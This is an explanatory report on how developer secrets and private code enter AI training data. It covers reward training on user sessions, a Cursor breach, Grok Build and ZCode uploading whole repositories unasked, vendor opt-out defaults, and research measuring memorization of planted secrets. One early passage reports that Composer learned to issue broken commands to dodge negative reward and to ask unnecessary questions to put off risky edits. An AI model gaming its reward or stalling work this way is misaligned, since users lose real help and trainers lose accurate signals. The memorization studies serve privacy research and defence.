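Cursor trains its Composer models partly on simulated work. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own tool. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version. It hasn't disclosed what was in the additional training data.

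Cursor also turns users' reactions in real sessions into rewards. Jackson and colleagues explain that the company used this method for Tab, its autocomplete model, before applying it to Composer.

The gains for Composer 1.5 were small. According to daily.dev's summary, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to issue broken commands, which could spare it a negative reward, and to ask unnecessary questions, which let it put off risky edits. These failures are good evidence that users' reactions change how the model behaves.

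The danger with secrets is that the model may be rewarded for writing them out. If Composer copies Ana's key into a new test file and she keeps the edit, the reward system may count the edit as a success. Nobody has shown that Composer learned a key this way. But Cursor can release a new version about every five hours, so a session could affect the model before Ana notices the mistake.

### Secrets in stored sessions

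In November 2026, Cursor confirmed that usage data it had kept for possible training contained working credentials. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs and trains AI models for others. Cursor had trained its Composer model on Fireworks' infrastructure, according to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

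The key opened a storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks, which held records of coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had Privacy Mode off. Cursor says it was "permitted to use" these records for model training. A few contained unredacted credentials, and the attacker used some of them to get into online services where Cursor kept old source code, customer support emails and other internal data.

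The attacker then used another stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

Greig (2026) independently reported the breaches at Fireworks in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Only Cursor has described what was in the session records, but the company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing detail.

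Cursor says that the theft exposed session records from fewer than 0.05% of users and API credentials from fewer than 0.01% of customers. These figures describe one storage area and don't measure how often sessions in general contain secrets. Cursor did not say whether it had trained on these records. The incident shows that live secrets entered usage data, stayed there for months and caused harm without any model having to memorize them.

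Cursor's data-use page says that providers such as Fireworks delete user data after use. That promise covers the provider's copy, but the stolen records were in Cursor's own storage.

### Cursor's own code in the training data

The clearest case of private code entering a model by mistake is Grok 4.5. A footnote to its announcement says that "an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase was accidentally included in training". The company left out the model's score on CursorBench, its in-house test of programming ability, because the snapshot gave the model an advantage.

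Cursor adds that the exact effect is unclear, that it has removed the data for future models, and that it is working on a larger update to CursorBench. Cursor doesn't explain how the snapshot got into the training data, how old it was, who noticed it, or why the code helped. A likely reason it helped is that some of CursorBench's tasks come from that codebase.

This is strong evidence because the company, which helped to train the model, admits that its own code was in the data. Many other claims about private code in training data start with a developer who sees familiar-looking output and guesses at the cause.

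The footnote doesn't say that the snapshot contained secrets or that Grok 4.5 can reproduce any of the code. After the October breach, Cursor reported that it had added secret scanning across all its code repositories, which suggests that some had lacked it before. So the snapshot may have contained keys, but there is no evidence that it did.

Removing the snapshot from future training also does not change Grok 4.5. Cursor disclosed the mistake in the post that announced the model's release.

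The mistake affected a benchmark, which gave Cursor a reason to investigate and disclose it. A customer whose code entered a training set by accident would have no such benchmark, and would probably find out only if the vendor checked and chose to tell them.

### Current defaults

For other tools, whether usage records become training data also depends mainly on the type of account. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced training on sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions, for users who allow it. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users had to choose in a pop-up window by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude.

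AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which tracks vendors' policies, lists Claude among the tools that train on user data by default. Anthropic calls the setting a choice. Both descriptions can be right if the setting is already on when the user first sees it.

OpenAI trains on conversations from consumer ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but not on business or API data by default, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI. The same rules probably apply to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because it works with either a ChatGPT account or an API key. AI Policy Log lists Google's Gemini as training by default, though Google's coding tools may have separate terms.

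Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK's environment department, says that Cursor's Free and Pro users must choose their own privacy setting, while business accounts have Privacy Mode on automatically. The guidance tells staff not to use the standard mode for government work.

Some developers use free models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. AI Policy Log's answer for OpenRouter is "Depends", because the data terms vary with the company that runs the model. Some companies offer a model free on condition that they may log the prompts, so a developer who switches models to save money may also accept different data terms.

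| Tool and plan | Does the company train on sessions by default? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | GitHub, policy from 24 April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot Business, Enterprise | No | GitHub, policy from 24 April 2026 |
| Cursor, individual plans | Only with Privacy Mode off; users choose the setting | Cursor, June 2026; Defra, undated |
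| Cursor, team and enterprise plans | No; Privacy Mode starts switched on | Cursor, November 2026 |
| Claude Code with Free, Pro or Max | Only with the training setting on; users choose at sign-up | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Code with Team, Enterprise or API | No, unless the customer opts in | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| OpenAI, consumer ChatGPT accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | The AI Downside, September 2026 |
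| OpenAI, business and API accounts | No | The AI Downside, September 2026 |
| Google Gemini | Yes | AI Policy Log, 2 December 2026 |
| OpenRouter | Depends on the model and settings | AI Policy Log, 2 December 2026 |
| Zed | No, unless the customer opts in | Zed, undated |

### What an opt-out leaves open

Opting out usually affects only the future. GitHub stops collecting data for training from the moment a user opts out, and OpenAI's opt-out doesn't apply to data the company has already used. If Ana's key went into a training run last month, changing the setting today won't remove it.

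The AI Downside describes a September 2026 discussion in which some ChatGPT users reported that the training setting they had turned off came back on after an app update or a change of plan. Others said theirs had stayed off, and OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. These reports are anecdotal, but checking the setting after an update takes a few seconds.

Feedback can be an exception. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. A developer who rates one answer could therefore hand over a key from much earlier in the conversation. Anthropic also makes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review, which it may use to train the models that enforce its usage policy.

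Anthropic does not train on the raw content of files that Claude reads through a connector, such as one for Google Drive or an MCP server. But if the user copies part of such a file into the conversation, Anthropic may train on the copied text.

Anthropic keeps new or resumed sessions from consumer accounts for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. A key in a stored session may still work years later, since half of the live secrets in the raw Stack v3 had already been public for more than two years. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training.

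### Business plans and zero data retention

Providers usually exempt business customers' data from training by default, but they may still store it. Anthropic normally keeps Claude Code data from commercial accounts for 30 days. Zero data retention is available for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan, but Anthropic has to turn it on separately for each organisation, even when the same company already has it for another.

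Zero-data-retention agreements can have exceptions too. Cursor has such agreements with its model providers, but when a developer uses her own API key, the provider's ordinary policy applies instead. Providers offer some models only if they can keep data, so Cursor leaves those models off until an administrator approves them. Providers may also store prompts that trigger their abuse detectors, even with Privacy Mode on.

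Administrators can often take the decision away from individual employees. On Cursor's team plans, they can lock Privacy Mode on. Zed's *Privacy for Business* describes a similar arrangement, in which members can't opt in to sharing prompts or code for training unless an administrator allows it. Administrator control addresses the ownership problem better than a personal setting does, because the organisation that owns the code makes the choice.

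The rules are harder to understand when a vendor adds a new product. In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, yu-iskw asked whether Privacy Mode covers Grok Bot, a general work agent available through Cursor accounts. A Cursor employee replied that it does, and that neither Cursor nor xAI would train on the data. Cursor's help page is less clear on this, describing Grok Bot as a separate product "with its own data flows".

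In August 2026 Cursor began hosting repositories through a service called Origin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had turned Origin on for paid plans without publishing terms for the code it would hold. Developers can connect their GitHub repositories to Origin, but GitHub's promise about private repositories at rest covers only what GitHub and its affiliates do with the code.

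## When have whole private codebases been uploaded or handed over?

In July and September 2026, outside developers found that two coding agents, xAI's Grok Build and Z.ai's ZCode, were packaging whole repositories and sending them to company storage without asking users. Nobody has shown that either company trained a model on the code.

### What Grok Build sent

cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, recorded the traffic of version 0.2.93. cereblab is the pen name of an independent researcher, who ran the tool on a Mac with a consumer account and passed its traffic through a program that decrypts and records each request. The secrets in the test files were fake. Each file had its own canary, a unique made-up string, so cereblab could tell which file any piece of captured text had come from.

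Grok Build sent data through two channels. One carried the conversation with the model, including the contents of any file the agent read. When the agent read a .env file, Grok Build sent the fake API key and database password in it to xAI word for word. It also included them in a session record that it uploaded to storage.

Some transmission is normal, so cereblab's complaint was that Grok Build had not redacted the passwords first and had sent a second copy to storage. Grok Build may still have had a filter that recognises only real key formats. Such a filter would have missed the test's fake values, which did not look like any real service's keys.

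The other channel, used for storage, carried the repository itself. To measure it, cereblab filled a 12 GB repository with random files that the agent never read. The model channel carried 192 KB in five requests, while the storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times as much, before cereblab stopped recording. The tool must therefore have been uploading files that the model had not seen. The uploads continued after the free account had used up its allowance of model requests.

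The clearest result came from a smaller, real codebase. cereblab planted a canary in one file, then told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway as a Git bundle, a single file containing the repository and its commit history. cereblab restored 47 files, including the one with the canary, and four commits from the captured bundle. xAI's server had confirmed that it accepted the upload. cereblab got the same result with a second codebase.

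cereblab ran the first of these two tests with "Improve the model" turned off, and the settings that xAI's server sent to the tool still listed uploads as enabled.

A Git bundle leaves out uncommitted files. But Grok Build could also pack a folder into a compressed archive, and the contents of those archives are less clear. cereblab did not test files that a developer had told Git to ignore. Willison (2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in their home directory and saw it upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything".

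A developer called wetlink, commenting on cereblab's report, found something similar in the tool's logs on another Mac. The logs listed 339 queued uploads from four repositories, and in one session the tool had treated the user's whole home directory as the repository. A queued upload can still fail, so the logs are weaker evidence than the captured bundle.

cereblab's report covers Grok Build alone. It isn't evidence about how Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini tools treat a repository, and one of the first readers to comment asked for the same test on other agents.

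### How xAI responded

cereblab published the analysis on 12 July, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, which adds that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. By the next day wetlink found that xAI had paused the uploads. The company had changed a setting on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything.

However, the upload code stayed in the program through later updates. Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, tracked this, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. xAI had turned the uploads off quietly and could have turned them back on the same way.

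Elon Musk then promised that all the user data uploaded so far would be "completely and utterly deleted". CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* reports that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, acknowledged that it had retained coding data from some users during the early beta. The company also turned retention off by default and released Grok Build's source code under an open licence. It said business customers with zero data retention had not been affected.

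SpaceXAI's statement said, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." This and cereblab's result can both be true. The "Improve the model" setting governed training, but wetlink found options in the tool's configuration file that did stop the uploads, and SpaceXAI may have meant those. These options were easy to get wrong, and wetlink first reported that some of them did nothing, then withdrew the claim after finding a mistake in the test.

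xAI also added a command called /privacy. cereblab tested it and found that it controls retention and doesn't limit what the tool sends.

As of cereblab's update on 14 July, nobody had confirmed that the deletion was complete. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) notes that developers may need to replace any keys and passwords in their repositories. Replacing them is sensible even if xAI deleted the data as promised, because deletion doesn't undo any earlier access. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the company did not explain why it had collected .env files and commit histories.

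### What cereblab did not prove

cereblab's report ends with a list of what it did not prove, and the first item is that xAI trained on the data. xAI's consumer policy allowed the company to use people's data to improve its models unless they opted out, and opting out did not cover data it already had. So the policy may have permitted training on some of this code, but permission isn't evidence that it happened. The storage area's name contains the words "code session traces", which would suit training data and would suit debugging records just as well.

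cereblab ran tests at four sizes but kept the log of only the largest, and it stopped that test while files were still uploading, so nobody knows whether all 12 GB would have been uploaded. It also did not test every combination of account and settings. The claim that xAI had not told users about the uploads is based on the installation script and the quick-start guide, and xAI may have disclosed them elsewhere.

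The report also retracts cereblab's earlier conclusion that the large uploads were failing. That conclusion was based on a measurement of the tool's network use that showed less than 1 MB leaving the computer, but the measurement had missed a separate process that did the uploading.

### The package that ZCode could not send

ZCode is a desktop coding agent from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) describes how ferstar, a developer who uses a pen name, found a 313 MB encrypted file in ZCode's folder while trying to free disk space. The file was a snapshot of a commercial project that ferstar was working on, minus some downloaded libraries. A status file beside it recorded 564 failed attempts to upload the snapshot.

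ferstar took the program apart to see where the file was meant to go. ZCode first asked Z.ai's server for permission to upload and for an encryption key. It then packed the workspace, encrypted the package with a one-time key, and locked that key with the one from the server. The package was to go to storage that Z.ai used at Alibaba Cloud. Only a private key held by Z.ai could unlock it, so neither ferstar nor ZCode could open the file on ferstar's own disk.

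ferstar argues that a company offering backups or rollback would leave the key with the user, and that this design exists only so that the server can read the code. The point about backups is fair. But a service that analyses code in the cloud has to be able to read it, so the encryption alone doesn't show what Z.ai wanted the code for.

ZCode had also saved a readable list of the files in a snapshot, which the Chinese technology site DoNews breaks down in *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026). The list had 42,411 files, and 86.6% of the data came from the folder where Git keeps its records. Most of that was a cache of large files such as images, which made up 56.8% of the snapshot and would rarely contain a password. The stored history, where a deleted key would be, made up 29.6%, or about 102 MB, more than twice the size of the current code and documentation.

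This large package never left ferstar's computer. The Next Web's *Z.ai apologised, open-sourced ZCode, and wiped the commit history* (2026) reports that a much smaller one did, from a public repository whose 538 files compressed to about 15 KB. ferstar's own evidence therefore shows that the upload worked and that ZCode tried hundreds of times to send private code, but it doesn't show that any private code arrived.

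Other users supplied some evidence of that. 杨 (2026), in *企业发函追责，智谱 ZCode 事件进入“合规拷问”*, reports that the developer Feng Ruohang examined snapshots of four workspaces and found a mark showing that the server had received at least one of them. The Next Web's *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* (2026) reports that he saw at least three uploaded files. The counts differ, but in both accounts data left his computer.

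### Z.ai's explanation

Z.ai apologised on the evening of 18 September, the day ferstar's article appeared. In a statement summarised in 凤凰网科技's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026), Z.ai traced the problem to code repository indexing, a feature it had turned on by default at launch. The feature supported rollback to earlier versions and Repo Wiki, in which an AI model reads a project and writes documentation for it. Generating the documentation could trigger an upload of the repository, and Z.ai said it destroyed the data as soon as the pages were ready. It gave all users an extra reset of their weekly usage limit as compensation.

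Repo Wiki would explain why Z.ai needed to be able to read the code, but not everything ferstar found. Old versions of a project's code are of little use for documenting the current one. DoNews reports that by the evening of the apology, Z.ai stated in its documentation that the feature didn't read Git's files at all. However, ferstar's snapshot consisted mostly of those files.

The snapshots were also more frequent than documentation would need. ZCode took them before each prompt and after finished tasks, up to 62 times in one session. When ferstar deleted a waiting package, ZCode made a new one within half an hour. Frequent snapshots make more sense for rollback, but a tool can keep those on the developer's own disk.

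Zhang Bingsheng, a security researcher at Zhejiang University, gave a more sympathetic account in *“发生得很突然”，机密信息被泄露？* (China Newsweek, 中国新闻周刊, 2026). He said that AI tools commonly upload Git history before they change code, so that users can undo a mistake, and that asking for approval at every step would make the tools too slow. He is right about asking at every step, but that doesn't explain why ZCode could not ask once, before the first upload.

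Z.ai had also built the uploads on purpose. The release notes for version 3.12.2, dated two days before the apology, mentioned an improvement to the memory used when uploading repository snapshots. That line disappeared from the notes after the story broke, according to 杨. The privacy policy listed only the text, files and code that users submitted in conversation.

### The fixes and the outside checks

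On 21 September Z.ai released ZCode's source code and said that version 3.14.0 no longer contained Repo Wiki or the process that made and uploaded snapshots. The Next Web reports that ferstar checked the code and confirmed that the upload code was gone. But the repository had only two commits. Z.ai had left out the history that would have shown when it added the uploads and how it changed them.

Z.ai also brought in two outside reviewers: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (a state research institute) and the security company NSFOCUS. *智谱完成ZCode开源并整改，承诺相关代码数据未用于模型训练* (吕, 2026) gives Z.ai's account of their findings. The academy found that the storage area contained no data. NSFOCUS found that the files and the storage area were gone, and that the new version had no remaining way to upload a repository.

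These findings are useful for anyone who wants to keep using ZCode, but they reveal little about what happened to code it had already uploaded. The storage area would be empty whether Z.ai destroyed each upload within minutes, as it said, or cleared everything out after the complaints. The findings also don't show whether anyone opened or copied the files first. Z.ai says it never used the code for training, and neither reviewer reported any findings on that.

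The company promised a full assessment report. According to TMTPost's *智谱回应数据隐私争议*, it also said it would publish a code security audit every month and reward people who report security problems. *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* (Li, 2026) reports that the company was preparing a zero-data-retention option for customers who use its models through its cloud platform. That option would help with a tool like ZCode only if it also applied to uploads that aren't part of any request.

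### A customer asks for proof of deletion

Chengming Technology, a small office software company in Taiyuan, was not satisfied with the apology and sent Z.ai a formal letter on 19 September. The Chinese business news outlet 红星资本局 interviewed the company for *智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复* (2026). Chengming said that ZCode had uploaded six of its workspaces, with 34,549 files and about 425 MB of data. The letter said that the material included full source code, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information.

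Chengming replaced all its credentials. It told 中国新闻周刊 that it had not detected any actual harm but its customers were pressing it for answers. It also said it had never turned on the indexing feature and had been using ZCode's privacy mode, under which Z.ai promised not to collect user data. If that is right, Z.ai's explanation doesn't account for Chengming's case.

The letter made twelve demands and set a deadline of 10 October. Chengming wanted Z.ai to delete the data, including backups and anything derived from it, and to certify the deletion. It asked whether Z.ai had shared the code or trained on it, who held the private key, and what "destroyed" meant. It also asked for logs showing who had opened, downloaded or exported the files. Complete logs would be better evidence than an empty storage area, because they could show what happened before the deletion.

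A Z.ai staff member told 红星资本局 that the letter was false information, and Caixin's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026) also reports that Z.ai denies Chengming's claims. Chengming's figures come from its own examination of its disks.

The upload that Chengming detected in the early hours of 18 September could have happened before Z.ai's fix, which Z.ai announced that evening. Chengming had already updated to version 3.12.3, released on 16 September, and cited the upload as a reason to doubt that Z.ai had fixed anything.

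Chengming also wanted to know which country its code was in. Its contract was with a company in Beijing, but ZCode's traffic went to a company in Singapore. 杨 points out that under ZCode's English privacy policy, personal data is usually processed in Singapore. Under Chinese law, a company that sends personal information abroad must tell the people it concerns who the recipient is and get their separate consent.

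By 20 September, Z.ai had contacted Chengming to arrange talks but had not sent a written reply or proof of deletion. Nearly 400 developers had joined online groups to pursue their own complaints. On 24 September, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered its security overhaul complete.

### Settings that did not stop the uploads

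Both tools had privacy settings that a careful user might have turned off and then trusted. The table shows what each setting controlled.

| Tool | Setting | What it controls | Did it stop repository uploads? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Build 0.2.93 | "Improve the model" | Training | No | cereblab |
| Grok Build | /privacy, added after the report | Retention | No | cereblab |
| Grok Build 0.2.93 | Upload option in the configuration file | Repository uploads | Yes | wetlink's tests |
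| ZCode before the fix | "Improve experience" | Training | No | DoNews, citing ferstar |
| ZCode before the fix | "Repository snapshot indexing" | Whether the server indexes uploaded snapshots | No | DoNews, citing ferstar |

According to ferstar's reading of the program, ZCode's second setting only specified how the server should handle repository snapshots after they arrived. The part of ZCode that made the snapshots started whenever the program did and needed only a logged-in user. The setting was especially easy to misread because its name mentions repository snapshots, so a developer who turned it off could reasonably expect them to stop.

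Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist, says in 中国新闻周刊's *明星公司，摊上事儿了* (2026) that code stays on the developer's computer when a tool reads the whole codebase locally, but once the tool uploads it, the developer has to rely on the company's storage, staff and promises. He recommends that tools index code locally, send only the parts a request needs, and leave out Git history, keys and settings files by default.

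Leaving out the history would have kept deleted secrets, such as the key in Ana's first commit, out of the uploads in both cases.

The evidence is stronger for Grok Build than for ZCode because cereblab captured Grok Build's uploads as they were being sent and restored the files inside them. ZCode's encryption prevented this, so outsiders had to work from the file list, the upload records and the program's code. The encryption protected the packages from anyone who broke into the storage without the private key, but it also kept the code's owners from checking what ZCode had taken.

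### Code that belongs to someone else

杨 argues that consent is a problem even when the privacy policy is clear, because the developer who clicks "agree" often doesn't own the code. An employee has no authority to give away a company's trade secrets, so 杨 thinks the company could have a claim against both the vendor and the employee.

A contractor who deliberately gives an AI company a project from an earlier job may be sharing code that belongs to a former client. Removing the passwords first would protect the client's systems, but it wouldn't give the contractor the right to share the rest. If the project comes with its commit history, it also includes every colleague's contributions, usually with their names and email addresses.

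## Which secrets does a model memorize, and how is that measured?

A model trained on a repository may be able to reproduce a few strings from it exactly, but most of the text only helps the model learn general patterns. To find out which strings a model memorizes, researchers plant made-up secrets in the training data and then test the trained model for them.

### Why training can store a random key

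General patterns in ordinary code help a model predict the next token. For example, a program that opens a file usually closes it later. The random part of Ana's payment key follows no pattern, so the model can get better at predicting it only by storing something about that string. Because training treats the key like any other text, the model can end up storing it even though it is useless for writing other programs.

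A key is harder to store than ordinary text of the same length. A key of 32 random characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, contains 192 bits of information, or 6 per character. A normal 32-character line of code contains far less, because a model that has learned the programming language can already predict most of it.

The same randomness makes a memorized key easier to recognise. When a model writes a common line of code, it may have memorized the line or put it together from general patterns. But it would almost never produce Ana's key by chance, so if the key appears in the output and wasn't in the prompt or in anything the model looked up, the model has almost certainly memorized it. However, Nie and colleagues note that models sometimes make up strings in the format of a key, so researchers have to check whether each one is real.

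### The canary test

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a way to measure memorization. They added a canary, a sentence containing a random nine-digit number, to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the billion possible versions of the sentence. The planted version was the most likely, and the next most likely, which differed from it by one digit, was about 15 times less likely.

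The canary's position in this list is its rank. The researchers turned the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. A canary ranked first has an exposure of 29.9, because log₂(1) is 0. A canary ranked 500 millionth, in the middle of the list, has an exposure of 1, and one ranked millionth, in the top thousandth, has an exposure of about 10.

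Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses someone would need to find a secret by trying the model's most likely strings first. A string the model never trained on could fall anywhere in that order, so the median exposure of such strings is 1, and a score around 1 is not a sign of memorization.

A canary can have high exposure without ever appearing in normal use. In the nine-digit experiment, the planted number began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who let it finish the sentence would have got a different number. The researchers could recover canaries with a systematic search only when exposure was near its maximum.

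The highest possible score also depends on how many strings are compared. Nobody can rank every possible 192-bit key, so researchers use a random sample. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) compared some of their canaries with 19,999 decoys, out of nearly 9 trillion possible codes. A canary that ranked above all the decoys scored 14.3, the maximum for that test, but codes outside the sample might still have ranked above it.

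The early experiments also showed that models can memorize secrets even when developers don't train them for too long. Carlini and colleagues found an exposure of 3 after a single pass through the data and 8 after three passes. In another run, exposure peaked at about the point where the model was best at predicting new text, which is when developers usually stop training.

In these tests, models memorized real secrets the way they memorized canaries. The team trained small models on emails from the energy company Enron and recovered two credit card numbers and a social security number from them.

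### Repetition, model size and context

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured three factors that make models more likely to output memorized text. They gave GPT-Neo models the start of a passage from the training data and checked whether the models produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

Larger models reproduced more passages, with a tenfold increase in size adding 19 percentage points to the share reproduced. Models were also more likely to reproduce passages that appeared more often in the training data, though they reproduced a few that were repeated only a handful of times. The largest model reproduced 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of preceding text and 65% when given 450.

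These percentages are high because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of its training data as a whole. To check how much a model could guess without memorization, they also tested GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

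More recent work suggests that the number of times a text is repeated matters less than the share of the training data those repeats make up. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They planted the same texts in both collections, up to 256 times each, including made-up biographies with random ID numbers. Models memorized a text better from the smaller collection, where the same number of copies made up a larger share.

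Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run used. A model would probably retain little of a key that appeared once in so much text. It would be much more likely to memorize the WalkScore key that appeared 57,029 times in one web archive, unless deduplication removed most of the copies.

Carlini and colleagues found similar results when they tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests words as people write emails. They planted canaries in training data with billions of word sequences. The model showed no sign of memorizing the rarest canaries, and even one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

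In code models, leakage can rise suddenly with repetition. *PrivCode* (2025) planted made-up personal data in code and counted how much of it the models reproduced. For IP addresses, which identify computers on a network, the average count was 0 after five repeats, so a test that stopped there would have missed the problem. The average was 26 after ten repeats and only slightly higher, 32.5, after 100.

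Context also matters more for some kinds of data than for others. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that one model reproduced 180 phone numbers per run when prompted with real training text, but only 76 when prompted with a generic email header. For email addresses the difference was small, 413 compared with 374. Keys are probably more like phone numbers, because a random string has no clue like the owner's name that often appears in an email address.

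### Fine-tuning and secrets in the prompt

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so each secret makes up a larger share of the data. During fine-tuning, the model also learns to predict only the target answer in each example, not the input. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the input's contents can affect memorization more than repetition does.

The researchers gave each canary a random code and always included the code in the target answer. In some training runs, the input also contained the code. In others, they redacted it from the input, so the model had to produce the code without seeing it there. After training, they redacted the code from the input in every case and measured exposure.

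| Model and task | Code visible in the training input | Code redacted from the training input | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, sorting bank customers' questions | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.3 by 16 appearances | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, working with screenshots | 1.4 after 128 appearances | 14.3 by 4 appearances | 14.3 |

These are median exposures. When the input contained the code, the models learned to copy it and memorized almost nothing. When the researchers put a different code in the input after training, GPT-OSS-20B copied the new one every time. If the input didn't contain the code, the models could produce it only from memory, and they memorized it after a few repeats.

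This result suggests that removing only some copies of a key from usage data can lead to more memorization than removing none. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on one of Ana's sessions, and its filter removes the key from her prompt but misses the copy in the assistant's answer. The model then has to produce the key without being able to copy it from the prompt, which is the situation that led to strong memorization. Removing both copies would be safest.

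The study covers only supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the whole text, including a key's first appearance in a file, where there is no earlier copy of the key to repeat.

When a secret appears in training also affects how strongly the model memorizes it, but the effect depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights. GPT-OSS-20B was trained on canaries that appeared eight times each. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 for canaries in the first fifth of training and 13.3 for those in the last fifth. When the rate fell during training, as it often does, median exposure was 8.8 for early canaries and 1.3 for late ones.

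Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in pretraining because their models could forget it if it didn't appear again. The OpenAI results suggest this advice could backfire in fine-tuning if the learning rate falls.

A secret can also become easier to recover because of other secrets in the data. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum of 13.3 when the data also included canaries that appeared more often. Real data contains both rare and frequent secrets, so a company that tests only rare canaries could underestimate the risk to its rare secrets.

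*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes "assisted memorization", in which a model can't reproduce a piece of personal data soon after training on it but can after further training. A test that finds no memorized data therefore applies only to the version of the model tested.

### How much can a model store?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the total storage capacity of a model. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization. They then measured how many bits they saved by using the trained model to compress the strings. As they added more strings, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter (model weight).

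If that figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for 150 million 192-bit keys, about five times the number of new secrets GitGuardian counted on public GitHub in 2025, so a lack of capacity wouldn't keep the model from memorizing a key.

But the model also has to learn from the rest of its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text, nearly 2,000 times its estimated capacity. In their own experiments with real text, models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns. When the dataset was large enough and all duplicates had been removed, the models were no better at completing passages they had trained on than passages they hadn't.

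That result is reassuring about the average passage, but not about a secret that appears thousands of times. Also, a model can use general patterns to complete an ordinary sentence it has never trained on, but not to complete a random key.

Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which was based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter when models had to memorize random labels. The differences show that capacity depends on what a model has to store and how it is trained. These experiments also tend to give minimum figures, because models might store more with longer or better training.

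Companies often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per parameter for an adapter on one model and notes that the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about 100,000 keys, so even a small fine-tuning job has more than enough capacity to store the secrets in its data.

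### Which types of secret come out most?

In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) compared six types of sensitive data in real code. They collected 9,000 Java files from The Stack v2, 1,500 for each type, and fine-tuned six code models on most of them for ten passes. Then they removed each sensitive string, gave each model some of the surrounding code, and checked whether it filled in the original.

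Each model had 1,200 chances per type. Adding up the results for all six models gives the following totals.

| Type of data | Times reproduced, out of 7,200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | 537 | 7.5% |
| Names | 387 | 5.4% |
| IP addresses | 386 | 5.4% |
| Email addresses | 360 | 5.0% |
| Passwords | 235 | 3.3% |
| Keys | 169 | 2.3% |

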